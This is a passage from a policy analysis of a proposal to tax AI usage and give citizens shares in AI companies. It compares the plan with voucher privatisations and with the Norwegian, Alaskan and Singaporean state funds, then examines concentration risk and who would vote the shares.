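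Shareholders also keep receiving their dividends if a company moves abroad, as Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI. A government that pays a basic income, by contrast, needs companies it can still tax.

The law supports Jensen's point about politicians. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits, so the government could stop the pension of a man who had paid into the system for 19 years. Shares in a person's own account are property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress could still tax the shares heavily, but the tax would fall on nearly every voter.

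This protection covers only the shares people have already received. Next year's shares depend on Congress keeping the tax and continuing to spend the revenue on shares. If revenue doubled each year, more than half of the benefit would still not have been distributed at the start of 2030. Cash benefits may also be safer than Jensen fears. Trammell and Ho note that developed countries continue to make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

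A harder objection is that the government could hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho liken this to the choice between cash and food stamps. If people can sell $1,000 of shares at once, the gift is worth about $1,000 in cash, and it differs from cash mainly because many people will keep whatever they are given. Defaults like this can have a large effect. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees at one American company saved for retirement when it enrolled them automatically, against 49% of those who had to sign up.

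A ban on selling would make the shares much less like cash, but the law would then decide when people could use their money. Jensen wants politicians to have less of that power, so his second argument becomes weaker the more firmly the scheme protects people from selling too early.

### The case for a pooled fund

Small accounts are expensive to run. On the same revenue path, the first year's $40 billion comes to $125 for each citizen. At $10 a year each, the accounts would cost $3.2 billion to run, or 8% of the money. A pooled fund with costs of 0.05% would spend $20 million. By the time the holdings reached $600 billion, the accounts would cost about 0.5% a year, which is tolerable but still ten times the fund's rate. A fund that paid everyone a dividend would also need a list of citizens and a way to pay them, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

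A fund could also hold shares in private developers more easily. An American company with more than 2,000 registered shareholders generally has to publish accounts as a listed company does. If the government registered a private developer's shares in citizens' names, the company would exceed that limit immediately, whereas a fund would count as one shareholder. More generally, Trammell and Ho suggest that economies of scale in managing wealth may be large enough to make a single fund the efficient choice, at least for people with little capital.

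People who own shares directly often sell because they need money, whatever the price. If AI companies lost half their value in a recession, many people would lose their jobs at the same time and have to sell while prices were low. A pooled fund could wait for prices to recover. But selling early is often sensible. Someone with $1,000 of credit card debt at 22% interest saves $220 a year by selling $1,000 of shares to pay off the debt, far more than the shares are likely to earn.

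Individual accounts also leave out people who aren't born yet, and about 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. A child born in 2035 would get none of the shares bought by 2030, except perhaps by inheritance, and would get shares bought later only if the tax continued. If AI companies made most of their gains early, the child would miss out on gains their parents had shared in. A fund that paid out only part of its returns could treat both generations alike.

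Pooled money can also go to the people who turn out to need it. Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes putting the tax revenue in a lockbox and designing the payments later, because nobody yet knows which workers AI will displace or when. Giving everyone equal shares commits the money before that is known. Waiting carries a political risk, though, because other groups may try to claim a large sum that has no owner.

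A fund with 10% of a company can get a meeting with its directors, but someone with $12 of shares can't. Millions of small owners would each gain almost nothing by studying the company, so most wouldn't do it. But whoever controls the fund controls its influence over the company. Under Senator Sanders's bill, the president would nominate the seven commissioners of a public AI fund and the Senate would confirm them, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports. A fund also doesn't settle how much people receive, as Alaska's long disputes over its fund's dividend show.

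### Vouchers in Czechoslovakia and Russia

The largest experiments in giving shares to citizens took place after the fall of communism. In 1992 every adult in Czechoslovakia could pay about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, for a book of 1,000 points and bid the points for shares in nearly 1,500 state companies. The government set the price of each company's shares in points. If people asked for far more shares than were available, it raised the price and held another round. About 8.5 million people took part.

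Few citizens could judge 1,500 companies. Viktor Kožený, a financier, advertised that people who gave their points to his investment funds could cash out after a year for ten times the price of the book. Other funds made similar promises, and together they collected about 70% of the points. Banks in which the state still held large stakes had set up many of the biggest funds, and some of those banks also lent to the companies their funds part-owned. So a programme meant to spread ownership gave control to a small number of fund managers, who had little of their own money at stake.

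Some managers and controlling owners then moved assets out of the companies, for example by selling them cheaply to their own businesses. Czechs called this tunnelling, and economists adopted the word. But Stijn Claessens and Simeon Djankov studied 706 Czech companies from 1992 to 1997 and found that those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and more productive. Small shareholders seem to have been too weak to make managers perform, and a large owner helped if it had reason to care about the company's value.

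Russia's vouchers were easier to sell. From October 1992 every citizen, including children, could pay a 25-rouble fee for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could bid their vouchers for shares at auction, put them in a fund or sell them for cash. Vouchers mostly traded for between $4 and $20. At $10 each, the whole issue of about 148 million was worth $1.5 billion, a tiny price for claims on much of Russian industry. Poor people who sold for cash during rapid inflation got very little.

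Workers and managers at most Russian companies had also used an option to buy 51% of the voting shares cheaply before outsiders could bid. Surveys by Joseph Blasi and colleagues found that these insiders held roughly two-thirds of the shares of a typical privatised company in the mid-1990s. The most notorious fortunes in oil and metals came largely from a separate 1995 scheme, in which banks lent money to the state and kept the shares it had pledged as security.

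David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy compared privatised manufacturers with those that stayed state-owned. They estimated that privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3% in Russia. Hungary had relied mainly on sales to outside investors, while Russia and Ukraine gave much more ownership to insiders and voucher holders. These results don't support the idea that spreading shares widely makes companies better run, though they don't isolate the effect of vouchers, since the four countries also had different courts and markets.

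Bridgewater's plan would start from much better conditions. American AI companies already have private owners who watch their managers, the listed ones have public share prices, and the law protects small shareholders far better than Czech or Russian law did. The public would also buy a minority stake instead of receiving whole industries, so wholesale tunnelling is unlikely. But middlemen could still offer inexperienced owners quick money for their shares. American firms already buy accident victims' rights to future compensation payments for much less than they are worth.

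### Hong Kong's Tracker Fund

Hong Kong is a closer precedent for a government that buys shares on the market and then passes them on. In August 1998, speculators were betting against its currency and its stock market. In response, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority spent HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion) in two weeks on shares in the 33 companies in the territory's main stock index, the Hang Seng.

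The government didn't want to stay a large shareholder. It had a new company with its own board manage the shares, and in November 1999 that company sold HK$33.3 billion of units in the Tracker Fund, an exchange-traded fund that follows the index. Ordinary investors got a discount of about 5%. Those who kept their units for a year received free bonus units, and those who kept them for two years received more. Further sales ran until October 2002 and brought the total to about HK$140 billion, more than the government had spent, because share prices had recovered strongly after the crisis.

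The temporary holder never became a permanent state fund, but the transfer took four years even with an efficient stock market and willing buyers. The bonus is also less restrictive than a ban on selling, because a person who needs cash can still sell and gives up only the extra units. But a bonus works better on large holdings. A 5% bonus would add about $6 to a $125 holding, too little to stop someone who is behind on the rent from selling.

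Hong Kong's buyers chose to pay for their units, so most had savings and wanted to own shares. Bridgewater's plan would give shares to everyone, including people with no savings and no interest in the stock market. Hong Kong also bought shares only once, in a crisis, across an index that included banks and property companies, whereas a token tax would fund purchases of only AI shares every year.

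### Trump Accounts

The United States already runs a large scheme of individual investment accounts for children under 18, called Trump Accounts, which opened in July 2026. The Treasury puts in $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 through 2028, once a parent claims the account. Other contributions may total up to $5,000 a year, not counting money from governments and charities (Morga and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Trump Accounts and automatic enrollment*).

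Parents opened about 8 million Trump Accounts in the first three months. The Treasury then began enrolling children automatically on 1 October, as CBS News reports in *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids*. But parents must still act to get the $1,000 and any contributions from employers, Almazora (2026) notes in *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*, so a child can have an account with no money in it. Families with the least time and investing experience are probably the least likely to act. If Bridgewater wants every citizen to own shares, the government would have to put the shares in the accounts without waiting for anyone to apply.

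When Trump Accounts were new, PLANSPONSOR explained that until the year a child turned 18, the account could hold only cheap index funds, and nobody could withdraw money except in a few cases such as the child's death. The investment rule has since loosened. Morga and Grantham-Philips report that, under rules the Treasury updated in late September, some wealthy investors can donate shares in individual companies. That makes it easier to imagine the accounts holding shares in AI developers, though Congress would presumably have to approve regular purchases by the government.

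After the holder turns 18, the law discourages early withdrawals but doesn't block them, which is a middle course between a free right to sell and a ban. Morga and Grantham-Philips list permitted uses such as tuition, starting a business and a down payment on a home. But the Treasury Department and IRS class the account as a type of traditional individual retirement account (IRA), and the owner of an ordinary IRA can withdraw money for any purpose. The owner pays income tax on the withdrawal plus, before the age of 59½, usually another 10%, though tuition is exempt from the extra 10%.

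Trump Accounts differ from Bridgewater's plan in who gets the money and what it buys. They serve children, who rarely have rent to pay, so locking the money away until adulthood does little harm. About three-quarters of the people in Bridgewater's scheme would be adults, some of whom would lose their jobs to AI. Trump Accounts also usually invest in a wide range of American companies, while Bridgewater would put everyone's money in one industry, which is riskier. A longer ban on selling would make people bear that extra risk for longer.

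### Rules for individual accounts

If every citizen could sell from the same day, share prices might fall sharply. Suppose citizens owned $600 billion of a $4 trillion group of companies and sold a third of it in the first month. If each dollar of sales lowered the group's value by a dollar, the group would lose $200 billion, or 5% of its value, and the people who sold last would get the worst prices. Congress could spread out the sales by letting people sell a tenth of their shares each year, or by letting each person start selling in their birth month. An exception for people who lose their jobs would help those the plan is supposed to protect, but someone would have to check the claims.

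In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving land and nearly $1 billion to new companies, in which about 80,000 people received shares. The law banned selling the shares for 20 years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely unless a company's shareholders voted to lift it, partly because Alaska Natives feared losing their land to outsiders. A temporary ban on selling AI shares could also become permanent, especially if the companies and their other shareholders feared a wave of sales.

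A ban on selling achieves little if people can borrow against the shares, because a borrower who takes the cash and never repays has in effect sold them to the lender. The law for the Alaskan companies forbids owners to pledge their shares. If an IRA owner pledges part of the account for a loan, the law treats that part as a withdrawal and taxes it. Bridgewater's scheme would also need to cancel private contracts that promise a buyer the shares when the ban ends.

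If shares pass to heirs, some children will inherit several holdings and others none. Most Alaska Natives born after the 1971 law got no shares unless they inherited them or received them as a gift, although some companies later voted to include younger people. The government could instead take the shares back when their owners die and give them to newborns. There are about 3.1 million deaths and 3.6 million births a year, so this would supply most of the shares needed. But people would then own the shares only for life, which is a weaker form of ownership than Jensen's argument assumes.

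If citizens held the shares themselves, debt collectors would take many of them from the poorest owners unless the law protected them. Complete protection would also shield a parent who owes child support, which is why the Alaskan law lets courts transfer shares in such cases. Congress would need to change the rules for welfare benefits too. Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, generally allows a single person no more than $2,000 in assets. Dividing $600 billion equally would give each citizen about $1,875 of shares, so a disabled person with $200 in the bank could lose the benefit.

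**Taxation.** If the shares counted as income when people received them, someone taxed at 12% would owe $225 on $1,875 of shares and might have to sell some to pay. Congress could instead tax the shares only when people sell them, on either the full sale price or just the gain since they received them. In Trump Accounts, the Treasury's $1,000 and the account's growth are both taxable on withdrawal.

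Some citizens would be hard to reach if they held the shares themselves. A 2023 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found that about 4% of American households had no bank account. The government could open the share accounts itself and pay dividends onto a card. People who don't know they own shares are a harder problem. Britain gave investment accounts to children born from 2002 to early 2011 and opened one automatically if parents didn't. In 2024 its tax authority estimated that about 670,000 young adults had still not claimed their accounts, which were worth more than £2,000 on average.

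### Units in a common fund

A single fund could hold all the AI shares while each citizen owned units in it. Suppose the first $40 billion bought everyone one unit worth $125. If the companies' shares then rose by 20%, each unit would be worth $150. The next year's $80 billion would buy everyone $250 of new units, or about 1.67 each. An existing owner would then have $400, and a child born between the two purchases would have $250. Because the fund would issue the new units at their current value, newcomers wouldn't take anything from earlier owners.

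This design keeps much of what Jensen wants, because the units would be private property and their owners would gain when AI companies did well. It would also be far cheaper than direct ownership, because one manager would trade the shares and citizens' accounts would only record how many units each person held. The fund could hold shares in private developers as well as listed ones, but if people could sell their units at any time, it would need enough cash or listed shares to pay them.

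The federal government already runs a similar retirement scheme for its own staff, the Thrift Savings Plan. Its members, about 7 million of them, have personal balances in a few large index funds, and its costs are very low. But members' ownership hasn't kept politics out of the investments. In 2020, after the Trump administration objected, the plan's board postponed switching its international fund to an index that included Chinese companies. An AI fund would face more of this pressure, since its managers might have to decide whether to buy shares in companies that were in a dispute with the White House.

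Poland tried a version with several funds in the 1990s. Each adult could buy a certificate for 20 złoty and exchange it for one share in each of 15 funds, which together owned most of the shares in 512 former state companies. People didn't have to pick companies themselves, which the Czechs had to do, and each company had one fund as its main shareholder. But private firms managed the funds for large fees that the government had agreed in advance, and competition between managers did little to hold them down. Many people also sold their certificates quickly.

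A US scheme could let citizens exchange their fund units for the underlying shares once their holdings were large enough to justify a brokerage account. People who distrusted the fund could then leave it without selling their stake in AI, and everyone else would keep the fund's lower costs. The fund would have to give people who left a proportional slice of its stake in every company, including private ones, so that they couldn't take only the shares that were easiest to sell.

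## How does the plan compare with sovereign wealth funds?

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Most of these funds grew out of oil income or budget surpluses, and together they now manage more than $15 trillion, according to the German broadcaster DW. Senator Sanders and OpenAI have each proposed one for AI. Bridgewater apparently hasn't. But anyone designing its scheme would face choices that Norway, Alaska and Singapore have already made, and could learn from their decades of results.

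### Norway

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.4 trillion) at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $400,000 per Norwegian, whereas a $600 billion purchase would amount to $1,875 per American.

Norway taxes oil companies heavily and owns part of the oil fields. All of this income belongs to the fund, and the government takes out what it needs to balance the rest of its budget. In practice, the government transfers only the difference. If oil brings in 700 billion kroner and the rest of the budget is 600 billion short, 100 billion goes into the fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) shows that the fund received 94 billion kroner this way in the first half of the year. Investment returns over the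 fund's 30 years account for about two-thirds of its value.

The United States has no surplus to save. The federal government borrowed about $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so under Norway's arrangement the whole token tax would go towards the deficit, leaving nothing for shares. Buying $600 billion of shares anyway amounts to borrowing $600 billion to invest. At 4% interest this costs $24 billion a year, and the public gains only if the shares return more than that.

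Norway's fund invests only abroad, mainly so that oil money doesn't overheat the country's small economy. In June 2026 it had 72% of its money in shares of thousands of companies, 26% in bonds, and the rest in property and renewable energy. It may not own more than 10% of the voting shares of any one company, with an exception for some property companies. The limit was originally 1% and had risen to 5% when Norges Bank, the central bank, asked for a higher one in its letter *The ownership limit for the Government Pension Fund*. Bridgewater's $600 billion would buy 15% of a group of AI developers worth $4 trillion, which is 1.5 times Norway's limit for a single company.

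Under Norway's spending rule, governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year. According to the IMF, this matches the fund's expected long-term return after inflation. If a fund of 100 kroner earns 3 kroner above inflation and the government spends 3 kroner, the next generation inherits a fund with the same buying power. The fund has earned 4.5% a year since 1998, after inflation and costs, so the rule leaves a margin for decades of lower returns. Parties in parliament agreed on a 4% rule in 2001, and the government lowered it to 3% in 2017. The rule is a political commitment, not a law, and governments may spend more in a recession.

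The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* estimates spending of 579 billion kroner in 2026, or 2.7% of the fund. The government proposed 608.4 billion for 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). Norwegians get no personal payment. The money goes into the ordinary budget, and in the 2026 proposal it covered 26.8% of spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

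Even a cautious rule can leave a country dependent on markets. Hansjörg Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, notes that Norway's growing reliance on withdrawals and the risk of a sudden fall in the fund's value have started a debate there about further limits on spending. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, warned in an August speech that a long slump would cut withdrawals just as tax revenue fell and the cost of unemployment benefits rose. He said markets could take a decade to recover from a depression, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

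Norway's parliament passes the law that governs the fund. The finance ministry writes the investment mandate and picks a benchmark, a list of shares and bonds with a weight for each. The ministry has a krone deposit at the central bank, Norges Bank, which invests the money in its own name and is therefore the owner of record. The bank's board adds its own limits. For example, Norges Bank's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires the share portfolio to overlap with the benchmark by at least 60%. Tangen's staff choose the individual investments within these limits.

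Ministers can't order the fund to buy a company's shares. Politicians can still influence its investments by changing its rules, but they have to do so in public. In November 2025, for example, parliament suspended new exclusions of companies on ethical grounds after the finance minister warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

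### Alaska

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state receives royalties, a landowner's share of what companies extract, because it owns the land where the biggest fields lie. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 per resident. A state corporation invests it worldwide in shares, bonds, property and private companies.

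Legislators can spend the fund's accumulated earnings by a simple majority, but spending the principal requires a statewide vote. Since 1982 the state has used some of the earnings to pay a dividend to every resident, including children. The governor at the time, Jay Hammond, hoped that people who got a cheque each year would defend the fund against politicians. This is close to Jensen's case for giving citizens shares. Hammond's plan worked for a long time. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no.

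The price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in 2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and its budget was short by billions of dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend formula didn't bind the state, and that the dividend depended on the state's annual budget like any other programme.

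In 2018 legislators adopted a spending rule that now lets the state withdraw 5% of the fund's five-year average value each year. The law doesn't set how much of this goes to residents, and legislators also left the old dividend formula in place. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that year after promising to pay the full formula, and in 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, much of it for the state university. Legislators argued so bitterly that they met in two different cities for a few days. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have given well over $3,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but a dollar bought about three times as much then.

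Alaska's experience supports Jensen's worry about politicians, since they cut the dividend there when they needed the money. But the fund's investments didn't crash when oil did, because the corporation hadn't put the oil money back into oil. An AI-only holding might not offer that protection.

Averaging makes payments fall less sharply when markets drop. If a fund is worth $600 billion for four years and $300 billion in the fifth, its average value is $540 billion. A 5% rule then pays out $27 billion, compared with $15 billion if the rule used only the latest value. The drawback is that the fund sells more while prices are low. If prices never recover, the payments shrink anyway, and the fund has less left to support them.

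Under any spending rule, Bridgewater's proposed fund would be too small to pay a dividend like Alaska's soon. A $600 billion fund would pay each American about $56 a year at Norway's 3% spending rate, or about $94 at Alaska's 5%. Paying everyone $1,000 a year at the 5% rate would require a $6.4 trillion fund. An AI-only fund would also have to sell shares to pay people, because it would receive little cash from dividends. Amazon and the private developers pay none, and Nvidia pays a tiny one.

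### Does a yearly dividend stop people working?

Alaska's dividend is one of the few payments that goes to everybody, every year, with no conditions. In a 2022 study, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu used it to test the common objection that such payments make people work less.

The study uses a national household survey to compare Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a group of other states weighted so that their average employment and other characteristics closely matched Alaska's before the dividend. Comparing Alaskans who got the dividend with those who didn't wouldn't work, because nearly everyone gets it. Comparing Alaska before and after 1982 would be unreliable, because oil was transforming the economy at the time. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the study repeats the exercise for states that had no dividend.

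The share of people in work was almost the same in the real Alaska as in the comparison. Part-time work was 1.8 percentage points (17%) higher in the real Alaska, so some people probably cut their hours. Jones and Marinescu suggest that residents also spent their dividends at local businesses, which then needed more staff, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. They found some support for this, as employment seemed to fall in industries that sell mainly outside the state but not in those that sell to locals.

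The result is reassuring about payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, but it can't show what people would do with an income they could live on. Because it comes from a single unusual state, a modest effect in either direction is still possible. The result also applies only partly to a gift of shares. If people couldn't sell the shares, they would have little extra to spend, so local shops wouldn't get the same boost. But shares worth $1,875 would be very unlikely to lead anyone to quit a job.

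### Singapore

Singapore's government set up Temasek in 1974 to hold its stakes in 35 companies, so that ministries could focus on policy and leave business to managers. Temasek is a company whose only shareholder is the finance minister's office. Temasek (2026) reports a portfolio worth S$518 billion (about US$400 billion) on 31 March 2026, and attributes the past year's growth largely to its listed Singapore companies and to profits on investments it sold.

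Temasek holds about 40% of its portfolio in Singapore-based companies, another 40% in direct investments around the world, and 20% in funds, partnerships and asset managers, and has roughly kept that split since 2018. It owns more than half of Singapore Airlines and more than a quarter of DBS, Singapore's biggest bank, and both stakes are larger than Norway's ceiling would allow.

Of the three funds, Temasek is the closest model for a large public stake in American AI companies, and its experience shows that such a stake can come with an obligation to rescue a company. When the pandemic grounded Singapore Airlines in 2020, Temasek backed a plan to raise up to S$15 billion for it and agreed to buy whatever other investors didn't. The airline recovered. But a government that owned 15% of an AI developer would face the same pressure if the developer ran out of money, and the developer may be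 a worse investment than an airline with a national monopoly on the best slots at its home airport.

Temasek pays dividends to the government, which may also spend up to half of the long-term real return it expects on the country's reserves, including Temasek. Citizens receive no direct payment from the company. Under the constitution, the elected president must approve the appointment or removal of Temasek's directors and any use of reserves from before the current government's term. The government says it plays no part in investment decisions. This system has worked under a single party, which has governed Singapore since 1959, and nobody knows how well it would work in the United States, where power changes hands every four or eight years.

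### The plan beside the three funds

| | Norway | Alaska | Temasek | Bridgewater's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Oil income beyond what the budget needs | At least a quarter of oil royalties | State companies, then returns on them | 35% tax on AI usage |
| Investments | Worldwide, none in Norway | Worldwide, many types of asset | About 40% in Singapore companies | Leading AI companies |
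| Payout | About 3% a year, to the budget | Up to 5% a year, to the budget and residents | Dividends to the government | The shares themselves |
| Owner of record | Norges Bank | State corporation | Temasek | Apparently each citizen |
| Protection from politicians | Separate duties and public rules | Principal safe without a statewide vote, dividend not | President's veto over key decisions | Private property, once citizens have the shares |

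Bridgewater's plan has the strongest protection for money already paid out, and the weakest spread of investments.

### When the tax and the shares fall together

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil and gas income mostly in other industries, and energy companies make up only 2.9% of its shares. In 2017 Norges Bank advised the government to drop oil and gas shares altogether, because the country already depended so heavily on the oil price. Nobody in the debate proposed using the oil money to buy more oil companies. In 2019 the government sold only companies that mainly explore for and produce oil, and kept giants such as Shell.

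Bridgewater would do the equivalent for AI. Suppose the public owns $600 billion of shares and expects the token tax to raise $320 billion in the coming year. The diversified holding in the comparison below starts with 30% in AI shares, 40% in other shares and 30% in bonds. Businesses then find AI less useful than they had hoped. AI share prices halve, and revenue from the tax falls by 40%. Other shares fall by 20% because AI spending was supporting the economy, and bonds gain 5% as interest rates drop.

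| | AI shares only | Diversified |
|---|---|---|
| Holding before | $600 billion | $600 billion |
| Holding after | $300 billion | $471 billion |
| Loss on the holding | $300 billion | $129 billion |
| Loss of tax revenue | $128 billion | $128 billion |
| Total loss | $428 billion | $257 billion |

Diversification cuts the total loss by 40%. It doesn't reduce the lost revenue, because the token tax pays for the purchases in both cases.

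Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund, models a harsher version in *Stress testing*. In its "AI correction", investment in AI fails to raise productivity, shares overall fall by 53%, bonds gain 10%, and the whole fund loses 35%. A 35% loss would shrink a $600 billion diversified holding to $390 billion. AI shares would presumably do worse than the average share, and if they lost 70%, an AI-only holding of the same size would fall to $180 billion.

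Even Norway's fund is vulnerable to an AI crash. Technology companies make up 32% of its shares, and Tangen told the pensions magazine IPE that people should worry about how much of the fund's value is tied to AI stocks. Bonds don't reliably offset losses on shares, and they lose money in the other three disasters that the managers modelled. The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026) reports that the fund's bonds lost 3.5% in the third quarter of 2026, while its shares rose slightly.

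Because the shares would be cheaper after the crash, the remaining $192 billion of tax revenue would buy 20% more of them than $320 billion would have bought before. If prices recovered, the public would gain from having bought during the slump. But the Nasdaq, an American index full of technology companies, took 15 years to regain its peak of March 2000, and many of the companies in it never regained theirs. Norway has a rule requiring it to buy shares after a big fall and sell some after a big rise. It can pay for the purchases by selling bonds, whereas an AI-only scheme would have no other assets to sell.

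### Is the concentration the point?

Supporters of the plan can answer that the public wants a share of AI's gains if they turn out to be enormous, especially if they come at the expense of wages, and that a diversified fund, which aims for a steady return, isn't designed for this purpose. On this view, AI shares work like insurance because they pay off if people lose their jobs to machines and lose value if AI disappoints and most people keep their jobs.

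Suppose AI succeeds and AI shares triple, while other shares rise by 20% and bonds stay flat. A citizen with $1,875 of AI shares gains $3,750, compared with $1,275 from the diversified holding. Someone who has lost a $60,000 salary to AI needs far more than either, but the AI shares give them about three times as much.

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, gives this view some support. The finance ministry asked the bank this year whether the fund should limit its exposure to the biggest companies. In *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, the bank advises against a limit, partly because it can make an investor miss the companies with the best prospects. In the bank's calculations back to 1994, a lower cap on single companies consistently gave lower returns than a higher cap or none. The bank also notes that the two major peaks of concentration in American shares,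 in the late 1960s and around 2000, were each followed by about a decade of weak returns, though two cases don't prove much. And the bank was defending an index that holds AI companies in proportion to their size, which is very different from holding only AI companies.

A bigger problem with the insurance argument is that the tax would already give the public a large claim on AI's success. At 20 times annual profits, $600 billion of shares is a claim on about $30 billion of profit a year. The tax in the example raises $320 billion a year, and that revenue doubles if AI spending doubles. A government that put all of this money into a broad fund would still gain a great deal from an AI boom. The shares have one clear advantage, which is that the public keeps them if a later Congress repeals the tax.

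The shares could also fail as insurance. If competition kept AI cheap and its users took the profits, people could lose their wages to AI while their AI shares did badly. A recession set off by an AI crash would also reduce both their wages and the value of their shares.

How much this matters depends on how much people come to rely on the shares. Losing half of $1,875 would ruin few households, and a small, risky holding in AI may be reasonable for people whose other income comes from work. If the tax ran for decades and the holdings grew until families or the federal budget depended on them, as Norway's budget depends on its fund, the case for moving the money into other industries would be much stronger. The scheme could start with AI shares and sell some of them each year to buy the rest of the market. This would be easy only if a common fund held the shares, because citizens with their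 own accounts would each have to make the switch themselves.

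## Who would vote the shares and govern the holdings?

Jensen wants politicians to have less control over how people benefit from AI. But neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net reports who Bridgewater thinks should vote the shares, or who should manage them until they reach citizens. Citizens who owned ordinary shares outright would normally be able to vote them. Before the shares reached citizens, whoever held them would have the votes, and might have enough to decide a close shareholder vote.

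Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI's wealth by how much control citizens get over the capital itself. A basic income gives them very little, since they can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives them slightly more, though they still have to act through the state. Shares in a citizen's own name could give them more control, but only if the shares carry a meaningful vote.

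### What shareholders can decide

In most American companies, shareholders elect the directors, who run the business. Shareholders also vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter, its founding document. Most of their other votes, including those on executives' pay, are only advisory. If 60% of shareholders asked a developer to postpone a risky model, the directors could refuse, and the shareholders' main remedy would be to replace them at the next election.

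Even that remedy isn't available at some AI companies. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of its shares but has about 61% of the votes, because he holds special shares with ten votes each. If the public bought 30% of Meta in ordinary shares, it would get less than 14% of the votes. Alphabet's founders also hold special shares, which give them just over half of the votes, and one class of Alphabet's listed shares has no vote. Microsoft and Nvidia give every share one vote, so a large public stake would have much more influence there.

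After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft held about 27%. But the foundation appoints all of the directors and can remove them, regardless of the size of its stake. Delaware's attorney general also required the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

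Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, has the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent, so a public stake could matter in a dispute over the trust. But the public's shares might not carry votes. The New York Times reported in 2025, from court documents, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no votes or board seat.

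### Giving up the vote

The simplest way to keep politicians out of company decisions is to buy shares without votes, or to promise not to use the votes. The Weiss Ratings investment newsletter *Government-Owned AI Isn't About Sharing the Wealth* describes a voluntary scheme of this kind, with the public as a "silent partner". Anthropic's planned 5% public benefit fund would also leave the public without a vote. According to *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, the company would own the fund, and American companies generally can't vote their own shares.

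If the public doesn't vote its shares, everyone else's votes count for more. Suppose a founder has 43% of a company's votes and the public buys 15% from other investors. If the public never votes, the founder has 50.6% of the remaining votes (43 out of 85) and controls the company.

The public could instead vote in proportion to the other shareholders, so if they split 60 to 40, its votes would too. In an ordinary election this has the same effect as not voting, but it makes a difference when a proposal needs a majority of all shares, as mergers usually do. Suppose the public holds 15 of 100 shares, other owners vote 42 in favour and 20 against, and the owners of the remaining 23 don't vote. If the public doesn't vote, the merger fails with 42 votes. If it votes in proportion, about 10 of its shares go in favour and the merger passes with 52.

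When the government took 9.9% of Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions, and received no board seat or special right to information. Anyone trying to replace the board therefore has to win about 56% of the other shares. With a 15% public stake on the same terms, the figure would be 59%. Such an agreement limits officials' influence over the company, but it also makes it harder for other shareholders to remove poor managers.

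The Intel deal also shows that a passive stake does little to restrain a president. Two weeks before the agreement, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met with Trump and kept his job. The government also got the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company owns less than 51% of its business making chips for other companies. This lets the government discourage a sale it would dislike without voting its shares.

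### Independent trustees

Congress created the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust in 2001 to invest railway workers' pension money, which until then could go only into government bonds. By law, the trust isn't part of the federal government. Railway unions choose three of the seven trustees, railway companies choose three, and those six choose the seventh. Trustees serve staggered three-year terms, must have experience of investing and pensions, and must act solely in the interest of the pension scheme and its members. An outside auditor checks the accounts every year, and the trust reports to Congress.

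Because unions and employers choose the trustees, a president who dislikes their decisions can't replace them. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government under the Constitution, partly because the president appointed most of its directors. In 2025 the court let President Trump dismiss members of two independent agencies while they challenged their dismissal, although the law allowed it only for good cause. If the president chose an AI fund's trustees, a law promising independence might not be enough to protect it.

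It is harder to say who other than the government would choose the trustees. Railway workers and their employers are organised groups with money at stake in the pension, but American citizens have no such organisation apart from their government. Congress could divide the appointments among the states, or let people with units in the fund elect the trustees, though turnout would probably be very low.

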